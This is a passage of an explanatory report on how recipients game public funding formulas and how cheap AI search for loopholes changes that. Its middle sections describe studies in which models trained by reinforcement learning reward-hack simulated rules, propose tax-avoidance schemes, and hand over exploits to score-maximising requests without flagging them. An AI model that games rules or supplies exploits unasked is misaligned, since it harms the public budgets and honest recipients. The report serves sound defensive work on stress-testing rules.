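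| Secret scoring (Colombia's second survey) | Bulk cheating became harder, but individuals still cheated | Weak | Less openness |
| Weights chosen to resist gaming (Kenya) | 11% less error when participants knew the rule | Strong, but for small stakes | Officials must estimate how easy each fact is to fake |
| Fixed pot | Arithmetic | Protects the budget, not the counts | Honest recipients pay for others' inflation |

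The measured successes are of different kinds. Spanish towns and schools under census-based funding changed what they reported. The evidence on V28 shows that heavy coding earned plans less, but it doesn't show that they recorded fewer diagnoses.

The table is also biased towards designs that nobody has studied closely. Medicare's failures are well known because MedPAC looks for them every year. If a similar body compared Dutch schools' scores with independent interviews of parents, or checked how American districts divide Title I money among their schools, those designs might look worse or turn out to work as well as they appear to.

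## How well can AI find gaps in public rules?

AI models can rediscover many of the known gaps in public rules, and at least one model has designed a tax scheme that appears to be new. It is less clear how much of this the models recalled from memory and how many of the schemes would work. In the main experiments, models wrote plans that nobody carried out, and a simulator, another model or a tax expert judged them. The results are therefore evidence about the effort needed to find a gap, which the theoretical models of gaming leave out, but not about the effort needed to exploit it.

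### The SocioHack experiment

In reinforcement learning, an AI model makes many attempts at a task, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. If the score doesn't fully capture what the developers wanted, the model may learn to raise the score without doing the task properly. AI researchers call this reward hacking, and it closely resembles gaming a funding formula. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model trained with reinforcement learning would also find gaps in public rules.

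The researchers built SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated rule systems, or environments. Thirty-two come from real rules on subjects such as insider trading, airline tickets and drug patents, where people had found loopholes that later amendments closed. The researchers removed these amendments, or patches, and kept them as an answer key. Another 20 environments are invented institutions with planted loopholes. The last 20 retell the invented ones in fantasy settings, such as a magical academy, so that familiar names cannot help the model.

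In each environment, the model read the rules, its role and a list of what earned or lost points. An airline passenger, for example, earned one point for every dollar saved and fifty for arriving. The model was not told to look for loopholes. It wrote a plan in ordinary language, and a second model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, worked out the plan's actions, their consequences and the points they earned. The model made 60 attempts, six in each of ten rounds. After each round, Gemini wrote a patch forbidding each successful exploit, and the model saw these patches in its next instructions. A plan that broke a patch earned no points.

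School-funding formulas were among the 72 environments, according to ThePrint's *AI has learnt a new trick* (2026), a news report that draws on an article in *Science*. Liu and colleagues describe one education example, a regional school system that can inflate its graduation rate by easing out pupils who are likely to fail. They wrote this example by hand and gave it to another AI model, GPT-5.1, as a template for the invented environments. Those environments cover ten types of loophole, including inflating a count, manipulating who gets a label, and clustering at a threshold. The published scores are averages over many subjects, so they don't show how well the model did on school funding.

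### What the 61% means

Gemini then compared the model's plans with the answer key. A plan matched a historical patch if it exploited the gap the patch had closed. Recall is the share of patches that at least one plan matched, and precision is the share of plans that matched at least one patch. Suppose the key has ten patches and the model produces eight plans. If six plans match a patch, and together they cover five different patches, recall is 50% and precision is 75%.

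On the real rules, the trained model reached 61.25% recall and 90.85% precision. The airline environment had ten patches, and the published percentages are consistent with ten in every environment. If every environment had ten, the model matched 196 of 320 patches.

The high precision is less impressive because a broad plan has many chances to match a patch. One airline plan matched nine of the ten patches. On average, the first successful plan in each environment covered 44% of the patches, so much of the 61% came from plans that combined several tricks rather than from many separate discoveries.

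Liu and colleagues compared training with three other ways of using the same 60 attempts. Repeated sampling asks the untrained model the same question 60 times. Re-prompting shows the model the growing list of patches without training it. Evolutionary search combines and alters the best plans found so far.

| Method | Recall, real rules | Recall, invented rules | Recall, fantasy versions |
|---|---|---|---|
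| Repeated sampling | 53.75% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Re-prompting with patches | 42.81% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
| Evolutionary search | 53.44% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
| Training | 61.25% | 51.95% | 52.10% |

Training did best only on the real rules, where it beat repeated sampling by 7.5 points, or less than one patch per environment. Single runs are noisy. In a side experiment, changing the training settings moved recall on the insider-trading rules between 30% and 60% with no clear pattern. Much of that noise should average out over 32 environments, so this small lead is probably real.

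In the fantasy versions, repeated sampling, which meant asking the same question 60 times, beat training by 8.5 points. Liu and colleagues note that the invented environments concentrate on planted loopholes, so there is little left to find after the first success. That explains why training gained little, but not why it did worse than repeated sampling. Training may have drawn the model towards variations on its early successes, while repeated sampling kept producing different ideas. A model trained only on the real rules later beat the directly trained ones by more than 15 points on both invented sets. That figure comes from the best of several saved versions of the model, which overstates its advantage.

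Recall may also understate what training adds, because it counts gaps regardless of how much each is worth. In a social-media environment, the trained model's best score was about 25 times the best score from re-prompting. This is a single example, and the points are simulated.

The result for repeated sampling is arguably more worrying for a government than the result for training, because any school district could ask an ordinary model the same question 60 times, while few could train a model on their state's funding rules.

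### Memory or discovery?

The real loopholes in SocioHack came from news reports, forums and policy documents, and the model had probably seen many of these in its original training. Its airline plan referred to one trick by the nickname travellers use for it. In the drug-patent environment, the patches roughly followed the order in which American authorities had closed the real loopholes, in 2003 and 2013. They then moved on to restrictions that Congress has considered but not passed. Those bills are also public, so the model may have already known about the restrictions rather than anticipated them.

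The fantasy versions are a better test because their settings, such as a magical academy, have no news coverage for the model to remember. The untrained model still found about 61% of the planted gaps there, so it cannot have relied only on memories of particular cases. But GPT-5.1 had built the environments around well-known types of loophole, and human checkers had made sure each one could be found. The model showed it could recognise a familiar weakness in an unfamiliar setting, which is easier than inventing a new kind of exploit. That ability may be enough to find gaps in funding formulas, since notches and discretionary labels are familiar weaknesses.

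On the real rules, about one in eight of the trained model's distinct plans matched no known patch. Some of these may be new loopholes, and others may be bad ideas. Gemini's feasibility ratings for the model's plans averaged 2.8 out of 4 on the real rules and 1.9 on the fantasy versions, so many of the plans may not be workable.

### One model as simulator and judge

Gemini simulated the consequences of each plan, wrote the patches and decided which plans matched which patches, so misinterpreting a rule could affect every stage. Liu and colleagues checked its matching against human judgement on 100 pairs of plans and patches. Two people labelled each pair, agreeing on 83, and a third settled the rest. Gemini's label was the same as the final human label for 93 pairs. It wrongly counted three plans as matches, including some that did what the patch required, and missed four real matches. These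 errors were few and went in both directions, so they are unlikely to explain the main result. People also accepted Gemini's interpretation of a plan's actions about 90% of the time.

The model may have learned to match the simulator's preferences, which is harder to rule out. To test this, the researchers showed the model pairs of plans and asked which would score higher. It chose correctly 54% of the time, barely better than chance, and they take this as evidence that it was exploiting the rules rather than Gemini's preferences. But a model can learn to write high-scoring plans without being able to pick the better of two, so the test only partly addresses the concern.

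Human checks of the judge also can't show whether a plan would work in practice. A school district that wanted to relabel pupils would still need teachers, assessors and parents to cooperate. Liu and colleagues accept this limit and describe their results as evidence for a mechanism rather than a measurement of economic damage.

### A hundred rounds of patches

In five of the real-rule environments, the researchers extended training from 10 rounds to 100, adding patches throughout.

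| Rules | Loopholes found | Patches at the end | Round with the best score (from 0) | Plans passing in the last round | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal procurement | 46 | 42 | 50 | 0% | 80% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 | 17% | 70% |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 | 0% | 30% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 | 0% | 70% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 | 0% | 80% |

The model found 219 loopholes, and Liu and colleagues report that it kept finding more through all 100 rounds. Many patches addressed the wording of an exploit but not its mechanism, so the model could rephrase its plan and continue. Spain would have made the same mistake if it had banned towns from registering weekend visitors but kept the jump in the grant at 5,000 residents.

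But finding more loopholes did not lead to larger gains. In the airline environment, the model found 65 loopholes but never beat its best score from the first round. Scores in most of the environments peaked and then declined. In the last round, no plan passed in four of the five environments, and 17% passed in the fifth, which would be one plan out of six. A single round is too small a sample to show that the model had run out of ideas. But a government would care more about the money it lost than about the number of loopholes, and by that measure the patches seem to have helped.

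The 58 rules added as patches may also have blocked honest plans, and a pass rate of zero doesn't show whether they did. Because Gemini wrote the patches, the experiment is a poor guide to how well an experienced human regulator would have done.

### Penalties and self-criticism

Liu and colleagues next varied the penalty for bad outcomes from zero to 20 times the normal amount. In the social-media environment, for example, the model normally lost 100 points for a suspended account, and it lost 2,000 at the harshest setting. Larger penalties delayed the first successful loophole but hardly changed how many historical patches the model eventually matched.

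This is weak evidence that fines would fail to deter a real recipient. The training reward depended only on how a plan's score ranked within its round and whether it beat the previous best. If six permitted plans all lost points, the least bad of them still earned the highest reward. A school district in that position could decide that gaming wasn't worth it. The result does fit the simpler point that a penalty has little effect on exploits that never trigger it, as many legal exploits would not.

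When the researchers asked the model to review the loopholes it had found, it flagged only 37% as exploitative. It was most likely to flag plans that raised an obvious legal or ethical problem and least likely to flag those that relied on an ambiguous procedure. It often refused when asked outright to hack the system, but almost never when asked to pursue the highest score under the same rules. A school official who asks an AI model how to get the largest possible grant might therefore receive an exploit without asking for one or being warned about it.

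Changes to the training process did not prevent this either. The most effective defence made the model's output less varied, and it reduced average recall in three high-stakes environments from 70% to 57%.

### Tax schemes

Tax law is a harder test, because a scheme may depend on how several statutes, regulations and court decisions fit together. *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) assembles 36 known American tax-avoidance schemes, 29 of them from the tax authority's public list of suspect transactions. The public sources leave out the details, so experts had to spend at least nine hours reconstructing each scheme. Many such experts charge more than $1,000 an hour, and at $1,000 an hour the whole set would have cost at least $324,000.

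The researchers gave two models from 2024 the relevant legal texts, a taxpayer's circumstances and a goal, and asked for a complete scheme. An expert graded the answers from 0 to 3. A scheme could earn full marks without resembling the original, as long as it worked legally and made basic commercial sense. OpenAI's o1-preview earned full marks for 11 of the 36, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 7.

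One of o1-preview's successful schemes appears to be new. It combines existing legal devices in an unexpected way, and Blair-Stanek and colleagues found no sign of it in court decisions or tax-authority documents. The model could have seen it in a private tax-planning document, but advisers guard those closely. The scheme is better evidence of discovery than anything in SocioHack because an expert checked the law, although it is one scheme out of 72. Someone had also picked out the relevant passages for the models from hundreds of thousands of pages of tax law, whereas a real searcher would have to find them.

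Blair-Stanek and colleagues argue that memory played only a limited part, because a model that remembered the known schemes could have repeated them and scored far higher. The models therefore had not memorised most of the schemes, but some of the 18 successes could still have come from memory.

In other tests, the researchers removed one step from a scheme and asked three models from 2025 to restore it. The best model did so correctly slightly more than half the time. The models were less good at recognising a scheme that would fail. The researchers changed one step in each scheme so that the scheme could not work, then asked the models whether it was at least legally arguable. OpenAI's o3 accepted 12 of the 36 broken schemes, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 14 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 20. When the models graded complete schemes, their marks matched the expert's only loosely,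 with correlations between 0.30 and 0.48.

Someone using these models to look for tax loopholes would therefore get plenty of ideas but need an expert to check them. At o1-preview's success rate, the expert would check a little over three schemes, on average, to find one that worked. If each check took five hours at $1,000 an hour, that would cost about $16,000, a negligible expense for a large company but not for a small school district. Loopholes in the arithmetic of a funding formula, such as Tennessee's 1,001st-pupil problem, are much cheaper to check.

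*Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles, 2025) translates legal text into a formal language that a planning program can process, which should produce fewer unworkable ideas. The method draws on earlier work that treated tax compliance as a software-testing problem. As Blair-Stanek and colleagues describe it, virtual agents explore what the formal rules allow, and the profit from a series of actions indicates whether it might be an illegal scheme. Such a program cannot rely on a rule that doesn't exist, as a language model sometimes will, but it will repeat any mistake in the translation. The translation is also costly to produce. Funding formulas may suit this method better than tax codes do, because much of a formula is already arithmetic, though a term like "learning disability" would still be hard for a program to handle.

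### Flaws planted in legislation

The lowest scores come from *Legal Zero-Days* (Sadler and Sherburn, 2025). In computer security, a zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. The paper defines a legal zero-day as an undiscovered flaw in the law that causes serious disruption as soon as someone notices it, without a court case, and takes weeks or months to repair. Its main example is from 2017, when several Australian politicians were found to hold a second citizenship, which the constitution had prohibited for members of parliament since 1901. The deputy prime minister had to resign, and the disruption lasted about 18 months.

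To test whether AI could find such flaws, volunteer lawyers took real laws on subjects such as food safety, copyright and data privacy, and made a small change to each that would stop it from working. In one puzzle, they narrowed the definitions slightly, so that the act still read like plain English but allowed conduct it was supposed to prohibit. The models received shortened versions of the original and altered laws and had to explain what was wrong.

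Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, solving the puzzle in 10% of attempts, followed by OpenAI's o3 at 6.7% and the other four models at between 1.9% and 5.2%. The margins of error are too wide to rank the models (Gemini's is plus or minus 13.5 points). The percentages would be consistent with a set of only nine puzzles, each attempted 10 or 30 times. Models received credit only for finding the flaw that the lawyer had planted, so a model that found a different but genuine flaw would have failed. Sadler and Sherburn expected human experts to do far better, but they did not base this on scores from lawyers who had tried the puzzles.

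Part of the gap between 10% in *Legal Zero-Days* and 61% in SocioHack comes from how success was counted. SocioHack counted a patch as found if any plan from 60 attempts matched it, while *Legal Zero-Days* reports the success rate of a single attempt. A model with a 5% chance of success on each independent attempt would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 60. The true figure would be lower because real attempts are not independent, and a model that misses a flaw once may keep missing it for the same reason. The *Legal Zero-Days* task was also harder, because the model had to follow one altered clause through a statute and explain the damage, while a broad SocioHack plan could match several patches at once.

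Repeating the attempts would cost very little, since the whole o3 run cost $24. If the set had nine puzzles, o3 gave 6 right answers in 90 attempts, or one for every $4. Someone without the answer key would still have to find the 6 right answers among the 90, which would take much more than $4 of a lawyer's time.

### Stronger models

All these tests used models that are now well behind the best, so the scores from 2024 and 2025 are a poor guide to what a large insurer or a well-advised school district could find today. The scores are more likely too low than too high.

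It is hard to tell how much too low the estimate is. SocioHack's main model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, is small enough for a university team to train cheaply. Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with four other small models, which reached between 46% and 52% recall on the real rules. Size made no visible difference within that narrow range, as a model with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) did as well as one with 9 billion from the same family. The tax tests give some evidence that ability matters, because the three newer models were much better at filling in missing steps than an older, less capable one.

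Wei Liu, who led the SocioHack study, told *Science* that more powerful models might find even more loopholes, according to ThePrint. That is likely, but the study did not test it. None of the models that searched for loopholes was at the frontier, so an essay on the forum LessWrong, *can we rely on law*, goes too far when it cites the study as a sign that "frontier models are exceptionally good at finding legal loopholes".

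In the AI newsletter *Import AI 460*, Clark (2026) predicts that automated systems will exploit so many existing policy processes that they cause an "institutional DDoS", a term borrowed from attacks that overwhelm a website with automated requests. The closest example so far may be the wave of fake applications to California's community colleges. But there, as in Medicare insurers' chart reviews, AI has mainly made a known method cheaper to use.

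## Which lessons still hold when finding exploits is cheap?

A recipient that cares only about money will use an exploit if

gain > search cost + execution cost + expected penalty

Search cost is the cost of finding an exploit, and execution cost is the cost of carrying it out. The expected penalty is the fine or repayment multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. Most of the evidence on formula design comes from years when finding exploits required expensive experts, so some designs may have looked robust only because nobody had paid for a thorough search.

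Suppose a state's school formula contains a gap that would let each of 1,000 districts claim a one-time payment of $40,000, and finding it requires a consultant who charges $60,000. Ignoring the other two costs, a district that hired the consultant alone would lose $20,000, so the gap stays hidden. If an AI model can find it for $200, each district gains $39,800 and the state pays $40 million.

A district also has to search without knowing whether there is anything to find. If only one search in ten turns up a $40,000 gap, a search is worth $4,000 on average, which justifies spending $200 but not most consultants' fees.

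The $200 is invented, but it is plausible for gaps that are easy to check, since the small models that Liu and colleagues trained rediscovered about half or more of the known loopholes in simulated rules. For a complicated legal scheme, paying an expert to check the model's ideas costs far more than running the model. At the success rate and fees in the earlier tax example, the full search would cost about $16,000, which a $40,000 gain would still justify but a $3,000 gain would not.

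The bigger problem with the example is that it assumes each district searches alone. Two districts that split the consultant's fee would each pay $30,000 and come out $10,000 ahead. If all 1,000 shared it, each would pay $60, less than the AI search costs. The consultant could also search first and then charge each client a percentage of the gain. At 25%, six clients would cover the $60,000, and at 3%, 50 would.

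Those percentages come from contracts described in *Medicaid Financing* (2005), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. American school districts paid consultants between 3% and 25% of the federal money the consultants brought in for the administrative costs of school health services.

### Consultants and Medicaid claims

States run Medicaid, and in fiscal year 2003 the federal government paid between 50% and 77% of what each state spent on it. This funding depends on spending rather than a headcount, but the incentive is similar, because a state gains whenever it can count more of its costs as Medicaid spending.

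Thirty-four states had hired consultants on contingency fees to raise their federal payments by 2004, up from 10 in 2002. The rise may be exaggerated, since the earlier figure included only states that regional officials knew about, and the later survey covered contracts going back to 1999. GAO looked closely at two states. Over five years, Georgia gained an estimated $1.5 billion and paid its consultant more than $82 million, about 5% of the gain. Massachusetts gained about $570 million and paid nearly $11 million, about 2%.

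Most of Georgia's gain came from circular payments. Over three years, hospitals and nursing homes run by local governments transferred $1.7 billion to the state. The state combined this with $1.2 billion that the federal government had advanced as its share of the planned payments, and paid the same hospitals and nursing homes $2.0 billion from the total. They gained a net $357 million, and the state kept $844 million to spend on its own share of Medicaid.

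Another project changed how Georgia billed for children in state care. The state paid one private home $37 a day per child for all its services, but billed Medicaid $62 a day for rehabilitation alone. Georgia described one of GAO's examples from this project as exceptional, but at 82 homes, about 43% of the total, Medicaid had paid the state more for rehabilitation than the state paid for all services.

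Clients shared consultants. A unit of the University of Massachusetts Medical School had contingency contracts with about 86 of the state's 356 school districts to prepare their claims for administrative costs, and also worked on school claims for Rhode Island. Massachusetts had given the same unit the job of checking that school claims were appropriate, which GAO thought created an appearance of a conflict of interest. Other states used similar methods without paying consultants. When one state advertised for consultants in 2004, it excluded several kinds of claim that it was already pursuing itself.

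Besides selling ideas, the consultants drafted changes to states' Medicaid plans, prepared claims and, in Georgia, taught case managers how to write notes that would support a claim. Much of their fee therefore paid for carrying out the ideas, and a good deal of that work was paperwork that AI can now help with.

CMS, which also oversees Medicaid, had only one financial analyst reviewing Georgia's claims of about $1.7 billion a quarter. The agency learned of the state's contract from a local newspaper. In 2003 the head of CMS told Congress that the consultants were "way ahead of" the agency. GAO found that many doubtful claims arose where federal rules were vague or CMS had applied them inconsistently.

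Both states said their claims complied with the law, and GAO accepted that most of the methods it questioned may not have been illegal. CMS objected that GAO had not established what share of the consultants' claims was improper. GAO chose the two states partly because they had many of these projects, so their gains are a poor guide to what the average state gained. But the report is strong evidence that recipients could already hire consultants to search for exploits, share the cost of the search and pay only if it succeeded.

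### What is left for AI to change

AI search may therefore change little for a large exploit that works everywhere, because a consultant would probably have found and sold it anyway. The rest of this argument is inference, since nobody has measured how AI changes the number of exploits that school districts use.

AI should matter more for exploits that only one recipient can use. A Tennessee district, for example, might gain by redrawing the boundary between two of its schools to push one of them over the state's 40% poverty threshold. Whether that works depends on the district's own streets and pupils, so a consultant who found the right boundary could not resell it, and the district could not share the fee with others. The original comparison between $60,000 and $200 therefore applies in full.

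Cheap searches can make small exploits profitable, even for small recipients. A consultant has to persuade each client, sign a contract and prepare the claims. If that costs $5,000 per client and the fee is 10% of the gain, the consultant would lose money on any district that gains less than $50,000. A rural district that could gain $3,000 would never hear from the consultant, but it could profit from a $200 search if the answer was easy to check. A thousand gains of that size would cost the state $3 million.

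AI could also make exploits spread faster. Suppose the $40,000 gain recurs every year and the state needs two years to close the gap. If a consultant signs up 100 districts at the start of each year, the state loses $4 million in the first year and $8 million in the second, for a total of $12 million. If all 1,000 districts find the gap immediately, the total is $80 million.

The expected penalty can fall too when many recipients act at once. Suppose the state can investigate 20 suspicious districts a year, chosen at random, and each district it catches loses $100,000. If 40 districts use the exploit, each has a 50% chance of being investigated, so the expected penalty is $50,000, more than the $40,000 gain. If all 1,000 use it, the chance falls to 2% and the expected penalty to $2,000. The exploit becomes profitable once more than 50 districts use it.

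This only works for exploits that carry a penalty. It is also limited because a thousand districts making the same odd change in the same year would be hard to miss, and the state could then rewrite the rule instead of investigating districts one at a time. A loophole that three districts use quietly for a decade may be harder to deal with.

### Evidence from hospital billing

No published field study yet isolates AI's effect on a school or municipal funding formula. The nearest evidence comes from American hospitals, which usually earn more when they record a more serious diagnosis or a more complex visit.

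Blue Health Intelligence, a data company linked to the Blue Cross Blue Shield insurers, attributes $2.3 billion of extra spending over three years to hospitals' AI-assisted coding, according to HFMA's *Payer study* (2026). An expert on the hospitals' side replied that the records had simply become more accurate. That could explain the total, but it is less plausible for one maternity diagnosis that doctors often treat with a blood transfusion, because hospitals recorded it more often while the number of transfusions barely changed. Fortune (2026) reports that in the hospital system with the steepest rise, an audit found that fewer than 20% of the cases met the clinical criteria. The audit doesn't show what happened in other systems or establish that AI caused the errors.

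Studies of AI scribes, which listen to a visit and draft the doctor's notes, have a similar problem. TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity reimbursement* describes research company Trilliant Health's analysis of six large hospitals and health systems that had announced they were using AI scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, their office visits shifted towards better-paid billing codes. Much else happened in those years, including the pandemic, and Trilliant Health leaves open whether the scribes are unduly influencing billing.

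A study at the University of California, San Francisco found that scribes had a small effect, bringing in an extra $3,044 a year per physician, and that insurers did not reject more claims, Healthcare Brew reports. Physicians also saw more patients, so part of the money paid for more care. The lead author noted that large health systems make most of their money outside office visits, so the effect could be larger for inpatient care. Researchers at the University of Minnesota School of Public Health are now using national Medicare claims from before and after adoption to separate extra visits from heavier coding.

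These studies all concern the effort needed to use exploits that recipients already know about. Hospitals, for example, knew long before AI that a serious diagnosis pays more than a mild one. The studies make it plausible that easier paperwork leads to larger claims, but they provide almost no evidence on whether AI helps recipients discover exploits they did not know about.

### Which designs depended on expensive search?

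The designs that resisted gaming did so for different reasons, and making exploits easier to find should affect only some of these designs. The last column of the table is a prediction based on how each design worked.

| What protected the formula | Example | If search becomes cheap |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Indonesia's poverty score | Weakens |
| Secrecy | Colombia's second poverty survey | Weakens, especially if recipients compare results |
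| Small gains | Minor weights, thresholds that affect few recipients | Weakens |
| Facts that others supply | Dutch disadvantage indicator, Census Bureau estimates | Should hold |
| No extra money for the label | Census-based school funding, V28's single weight for diabetes | Should hold for that label |
| People physically present | Colombia's surprise headcounts | Should hold |
| The recipient's own documents | Disability assessments, medical charts | Depends on the cost of forgery |
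| Activity logs | Ohio's log-in records | Depends on the cost of forgery |
| A fixed total | Title I, Spain's municipal grant | Budget holds, honest recipients may lose more |

If a few thousand Indonesian applicants entered their survey answers into an app and later reported whether they had qualified, the app could use ordinary statistics to roughly estimate the secret weights. It could then show the next applicant what to hide, though hiding it would be no easier than before.

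Complexity may even become a weakness, because any two parts of a formula might interact in an unexpected way. A formula with 10 parts has 45 such pairs, and one with 20 parts has 190. An official or consultant may check only the obvious pairs, but software can check them all. Extra detail can still be worthwhile if it makes funding match need more closely, but a state should no longer treat a formula's difficulty as protection against exploits.

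The Dutch indicator should hold up much better, because a school that knows exactly how the score works still can't change where a pupil's mother went to school. Removing the reward for a label, as V28 did for the more serious grades of diabetes, is similarly robust, because searching for exploits can't restore the reward.

Protecting one count from manipulation can still shift the search for exploits to another. Census-based funding slightly raises the amount paid for each enrolled pupil, which makes it more profitable to keep children on the rolls after they leave. The state would still need to check that pupils exist.

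Logs and documents are the hardest to classify, because recipients often produce them. If an Ohio online school had hired people at $15 an hour to impersonate its absent pupils for the full 920 hours, each pupil would have cost $13,800 and brought in $5,900 in funding. The fraud would have been profitable only if one person could run at least three accounts at once. If a chatbot can do the same work for $50, the fraud is profitable with a single account, and the state can no longer rely on the log to prevent it.

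Colombia's audit had a similar weakness, because the auditors accepted grade records or exam papers as evidence that an absent child was real. The short deadline for disputing a finding left people little time to forge a term's work, but AI could draft it in minutes. A supervised test or a second visit to see the child would be much harder to fake. Disability labels would also be harder to fake if an independent assessor examined the child instead of relying on a file the district wrote.

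The weights that Björkegren and colleagues designed in Kenya remain useful only while the measured costs of manipulation are roughly right. A state that adopted the method would have to repeat the measurements when new tools appeared.

### Attack and defence

Governments can use the same AI models as recipients to find gaps in their own rules, but it is uncertain whether they would stay ahead.

Because the state writes the rules, it can search them for loopholes before anyone else does. It can work in private, take as long as it likes and change the draft before anyone has a financial interest in keeping a loophole open. Liu and colleagues suggest using their method this way, and according to ThePrint, their co-author Yulan He argued that governments could use AI to stress-test laws. Finding a loophole takes much the same skill whether the aim is to close it or exploit it. When Sadler and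 Sherburn tested whether models could find planted legal flaws, they told the models to act as reviewers for Australia's parliamentary drafting office.

A search that costs each district $200 is also cheap for the state. Suppose a single AI search has a 1% chance of finding a particular gap. If 1,000 districts each search once, about ten will find it. For $60,000, the price of the consultant in the first example, the state could search 300 times and have about a 95% chance of finding the gap before publication. The 95% figure assumes that the searches are independent, but repeated attempts with one model are not. The $60,000 also leaves out the cost of checking false alarms.

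Governments have other advantages. They can restrict what recipients can do, for example by paying only for categories on a fixed list, and decide what evidence a claim needs. A large government may also be able to buy more computing power or get earlier access to a strong model. Governments can also add a general clause that lets officials refuse money for arrangements whose main purpose is to raise a payment. Officials could then block exploits nobody had foreseen, but the clause would restore some of the discretion that formulas were meant to remove.

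Researchers can also give authorities an advantage by controlling who sees the loopholes they find. Blair-Stanek and colleagues gave all 36 of their tax schemes to researchers at the American tax authority but published only five, partly to keep the rest from people who want to use AI to avoid tax. However, *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* notes that only a handful of studies have tried to identify loopholes before taxpayers use them.

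Recipients may have an advantage over the state in finding exploits, partly because they have more time. Once a formula is public, they can keep searching it for years, with better models than the state had when it wrote the rule. They also know things the state doesn't, such as which pupils are close to qualifying for a label or which assessor is lenient. If an exploit depends on those facts, the state could search 300 times and still miss it. Public agencies also tend to adopt new software slowly, and most existing formulas have been public for years, so the state has already lost its chance to search them before recipients could.

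Repairs are slow too. Sadler and Sherburn point out that a software company can issue a patch quickly, while a flaw in a law may need new legislation. Even an agency's own guidance can take years, as it did in Medicaid. From about 2002, CMS refused several states' requests to bill for case management that other state programmes already had to provide. But it let similar arrangements that it had approved earlier in Georgia and Massachusetts continue while it prepared new guidance. GAO found that CMS had been working on the guidance for more than two years and still had not issued it by May 2005. Negotiation was faster in some cases. By June 2005, 23 states had agreed to end at least one financing practice that CMS considered improper.

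Checking claims by computer could make up for some of this delay, but it can also reject valid claims. According to the American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026), some insurers use automated tools to deny part of what hospitals claim, and often reverse the decision after an expensive appeal. The association represents the hospitals that lose money this way, so it has reason to stress the mistakes. Still, a state that automated its checks on school claims would also risk making honest districts appeal for money they were owed.

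The attacker's often-cited advantage of needing only one success matters less for funding than for computer security, because one exploit in a school formula usually loses a limited sum and the state can change next year's payments. The experiments show that both sides could search for exploits cheaply, but in the best real-world evidence, from Medicaid, recipients searched harder than the agency paying them. AI won't reverse that if the agency doesn't use it or can't act on what it finds. In the example where 1,000 districts each gain $40,000 a year, every month the state takes to close a known gap costs it about $3.3 million.

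## How can a formula be tested before launch and repaired afterwards?

Gaps in a formula are easiest to close before any money is paid out. Simple arithmetic is enough to find many of them, and a notch is among the easiest to spot.

### Removing a notch

Suppose a state pays a district $500 per pupil if at least 40% of its pupils are poor. A district with 5,000 pupils, of whom 1,990 are poor, is at 39.8% and gets nothing. Classifying ten more pupils as poor would bring it $2.5 million, or $250,000 for each of the ten.

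If the state pays $1,250 per poor pupil instead, a district with 2,000 poor pupils still receives $2.5 million, but the ten extra labels bring in only $12,500.

The earlier model of a district's choice shows how much this helps. Suppose each false label costs $50 more than the one before. Under the old formula, a district ten labels short of the threshold could spend $2,500 on false labels and gain $2.5 million. Even a district 316 labels short would roughly break even by faking them all. Under the new formula, a district would add 25 false labels, more than the ten before, but collect only $31,250. However, every district now has a small reason to inflate its count, including those that were nowhere near 40%. It would take 80 districts adding 25 labels each to cost the state as much as one district crossing the old threshold.

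The redesign also changes who gets the money. The table shows three districts with 5,000 pupils each.

| Poor pupils | $500 per pupil from 40% | $1,250 per poor pupil | $833.33 per poor pupil |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $0 | $1,250,000 | $833,333 |
| 2,000 | $2,500,000 | $2,500,000 | $1,666,667 |
| 3,000 | $2,500,000 | $3,750,000 | $2,500,000 |
| Total | $5,000,000 | $7,500,000 | $5,000,000 |

To keep its total spending at $5 million, this state would have to cut the rate to $833.33, and the middle district would lose a third of its grant. A legislature that wants to concentrate money on poor districts could use a ramp, with the payment rising evenly from nothing at 30% to $500 per pupil at 40%. Each label on the ramp would be worth $5,000 to a district of this size, which is four times the $1,250 rate but a fiftieth of the gain from crossing the notch.

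### Averaging over three years

States sometimes pay on a three-year average to smooth out jumps in the count. This delays the gain from inflating the count but doesn't reduce it. If a district falsely labels ten pupils for one year, at $1,250 each, the average rises by 3.33 pupils in each of three years. The district collects $4,167 a year for three years, which adds up to the same $12,500 it would have collected without averaging.

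Averaging doesn't fix a notch either. A district that normally has 1,990 poor pupils could report 2,020 in one year, which would lift its average to 2,000 for three years. Thirty false labels would then bring in $7.5 million, which is still $250,000 each.

The delay does give auditors time. If they find the ten false labels before the second payment, two-thirds of the money will still be unpaid. But the delay also leaves honest districts short of money when their needs grow. A district that gains 300 poor pupils after a factory closes should get another $375,000 a year, but it would receive only $125,000 of that in the first year and $250,000 in the second.

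### Testing a draft

To test a formula, the state first lists every input and who controls it, then calculates what a recipient gains by changing each input by one unit. This calculation alone would miss the problem in the district with 1,990 poor pupils, which gains nothing from one more label under the old formula. The state also has to repeat the calculation at every threshold, or look for the smallest change that increases funding.

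| Change | Who controls it | Smallest change that pays, old formula | Gain per pupil, old formula | Gain per pupil, new formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label enrolled pupils as poor | School staff, parents | 10 pupils | $250,000 | $1,250 |
| Enrol more poor pupils | District, parents | 17 pupils | $147,559 | $1,250 |
| Move better-off pupils to a separately funded school | District, parents | 25 pupils | $99,500 | $0 |

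The last row is easy to overlook because the district gains by having fewer pupils. With 25 fewer better-off pupils, its 1,990 poor pupils make up exactly 40% of the remaining 4,975.

The third step is red-teaming, which means attacking one's own rule to find its gaps. It can reveal exploits that leave every total unchanged. For example, a district with 5,000 pupils and a poverty rate of 30% could split in half and put 1,000 of its 1,500 poor pupils in one half. That half would reach 40% and collect $1.25 million. Former district finance officers and school assessors would make good attackers because they know which records nobody checks. An AI model can try many more combinations if the state gives it the draft rule, figures for some invented districts and the goal of maximising the payment.

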